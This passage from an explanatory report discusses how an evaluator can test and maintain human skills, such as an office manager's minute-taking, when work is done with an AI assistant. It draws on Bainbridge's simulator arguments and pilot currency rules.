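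Simulation lets the evaluator use the same cases for everyone, include rare failures and know the right answers, without anyone getting hurt. Its main drawback is that people know they are taking a test and may be unusually careful. Simulation doesn't have to be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For the office manager, recorded meetings are nearly as good as real ones and cost little, so simulation is the better choice. For a surgeon or pilot, the evaluator could use simulation for emergencies and supervised real work for routine skills.

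How often people need to practice depends on the skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Under the American rules Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who haven't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly on instruments after six months. Some military tasks are an extreme case because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out, soldiers must always be ready to perform them but may never do so for real.

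No comparable figures exist for work with AI assistants. Since the people in the 1971 experiment had forgotten procedures after four months, a test every three months is a reasonable start for work that depends on judgment and memory. At six meetings a week, that means the manager would take minutes by hand at about one meeting in 78. The evaluator can test her less often if her scores hold steady for a year, but if they fall between tests, the manager needs more practice.

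These tests are also practice, so they may preserve the skill they measure. To find out, the evaluator could test some staff only twice, before the assistant arrives and a year later. If these people do worse than those tested every quarter, the company should keep the quarterly tests after the evaluation ends.
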